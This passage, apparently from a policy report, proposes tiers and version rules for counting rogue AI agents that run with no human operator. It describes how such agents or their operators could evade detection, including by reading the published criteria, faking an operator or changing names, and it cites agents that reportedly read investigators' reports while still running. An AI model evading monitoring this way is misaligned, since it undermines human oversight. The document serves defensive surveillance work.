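Specificity is the easier half to measure. Fagerland found about two dozen copies of the same control program in malicious use, and each could provide look-alikes whose operator is on record. Graders would assign each look-alike a tier based only on what a victim would see. If they wrongly counted none of 3,000 look-alikes as cases, the true error rate would probably be below 0.1%, the figure for the strict definition above. Gathering 3,000 independent examples would be slow, but 300 with no errors would still mean the rate was probably below 1%.

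Measuring the draft definition's sensitivity requires true cases. The best substitute is a staged case, in which researchers release an agent into a closed network with a little money and no further instructions, and graders try to classify it from outside. Bollinger and colleagues recommend similar exercises for testing behavioural signs. The results would show how well the draft identifies agents that researchers have imagined, but a real one might behave differently, so the objection still holds for sensitivity.

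### Companies that hold the decisive records

An agent's reasoning, its requests to a model and its bills are usually stored on a company's servers. One specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that companies were "deeply unlikely" to share such data voluntarily, and that only regulation would change this. Under the draft, a company could keep a case in the suspected tier by not replying to requests for the data.

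Fetterman considers the swarm activity linked to OpenAI fully traceable through public records, which suggests that such records can help investigators find an agent's operator. Proving that an agent has no operator is harder, because one may appear only in private records. Public evidence can therefore rule out a case more easily than it can confirm one.

Developers' records may also matter less in a true rogue case than in the incidents so far. If an agent ran a downloaded model on a rented server, the developer would have no logs of it, and the best evidence would be the server's disk and the hosting company's payment records. For agents that use a company's closed model, whoever keeps the count could publish how many suspected cases are waiting for an answer from each company. This wouldn't produce the records, but it would keep readers from taking a company's silence to mean there were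 no cases.

### Agents that read the criteria

Unlike a microbe, an agent with web access can read the case definition used to identify it. The Amap agents apparently read the searchers' report while still running. Bollinger and colleagues warn that operators or agents could learn to evade any monitoring method that becomes well known. They published their general framework but suggest keeping detailed detection signatures within a restricted group.

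The same division would suit the draft. Its criteria must be public so that others can check the count, but the specific strings and addresses that searchers look for don't have to be. Some criteria are also hard to evade. An agent can easily change its name, but it can't run without computing power that is either paid for or stolen.

The clause about operators is the easiest to exploit. An agent could open accounts in an invented person's name, or pay a real person to claim to be its operator. Conversely, a hacker could blame their own break-in on an agent that had supposedly escaped. Investigators should ask anyone who claims to be the operator to stop the agent while they watch. If the agent stops, it has an operator, and if it doesn't, the claim proves little. Investigators can't run this test once the agent has stopped for other reasons, so for past incidents they have to rely on records.

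### Points and probabilities as alternatives

Tiers also conceal differences between cases, since one suspected case may have a 1% chance of being real and another a 30% chance. A small difference in evidence can also put two nearly identical sightings in different tiers.

A points score would show finer gradations. The Institute for Security and Technology does something similar for severity, listing three or more indicators in a single case among the signs of its Level 4. But points would let strength on one criterion make up for failure on another. Suppose graders gave up to three points each for autonomy, self-funding, persistence and the absence of an operator, and one for a second body's check. The Hugging Face attack, which had a known operator, would get three points for autonomy and one for the check, for a total of four. An unexplained agent with faint signs of autonomy (one point)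 and a failed search for its operator (two points) would score only three, and so rank lower even though it might be a real rogue agent. The table avoids this because an N on one criterion can't be offset by strength on another.

A points system would also count some evidence more than once. The names, answers and backup pages on DseWiki would each add points, although they are a single line of evidence.

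Having graders assign each sighting a probability deals with the problem more directly, because the probabilities add up to the expected number of true cases. With 200 suspected cases at 2% each, 10 probable cases at 40% each and one confirmed case at 95%, the tiers total 211 cases, but the expected number of true cases is about nine.

Graders who agree on the evidence can still disagree on the probability. Suppose the evidence is 100 times as likely if the agent is rogue as if it is not. A grader who thinks that one sighting in 1,000 is real puts the probability at 9%, while one who thinks that one in 100 is real puts it at 50%. A tier depends only on the evidence, not on that starting assumption, so two offices are more likely to assign the same tier.

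It is probably best to count cases by tier and publish, for each tier, the estimated probability that a case is a rogue agent. Graders could check these estimates as sightings are resolved, but they have little evidence so far. DseWiki and the Amap agents would both have begun as suspected cases, and both turned out to have operators. Two cases are far too few for an estimate, and the sample is skewed because companies can resolve a sighting quickly when the agents are their own.

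### Dating and revising the definition

CSTE gives each position statement a number, such as 23-MCH-01, whose first two digits appear to stand for the year. A definition for AI agents will need revising more often than most disease definitions, so the version should appear with every grade. These rules would keep the changes visible:

- Each version has a number and a starting date, and new versions take effect only on 1 January. If an emergency forces an earlier change, the new figures go in a separate series until then.
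- Each case record gives the date of the earliest known activity, the date of the first report, the date of every change of grade and the last date when an operator was known to be in control.
- New evidence can change a grade at any time under the same version. The record shows the old grade as well as the new one.
- Before a revision, graders apply the old and new wording to a fixed set of past sightings. If no grade changes, the revision is a clarification, such as 1.1. If any grade changes, it becomes version 2.0.
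- After a full revision, graders classify all new sightings under both versions for at least a year and publish both counts.
- A tier whose meaning has changed carries its version number in every chart, as in "confirmed (version 2)".
- A separate log lists changes in how people search, including new sources, new tools and a different model for screening.

The rule about past sightings would apply even to changes that look like minor rewording. Requiring operators to be aware of their agents would add only a few words to the draft, but it would change the grade of the Hugging Face attack and so require version 2.0. Graders could then use the date of last known control to apply the new requirement to older files.

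Under version 1.0, the entry for DseWiki would date its earliest known activity to May 2026 and the first report to 4 September 2026. The case would be listed as suspected from 4 September, then reclassified as unauthorised agent activity by 7 September, after OpenAI acknowledged the agents. It would therefore appear on a chart of suspected cases drawn on 5 September but not on one drawn a week later.
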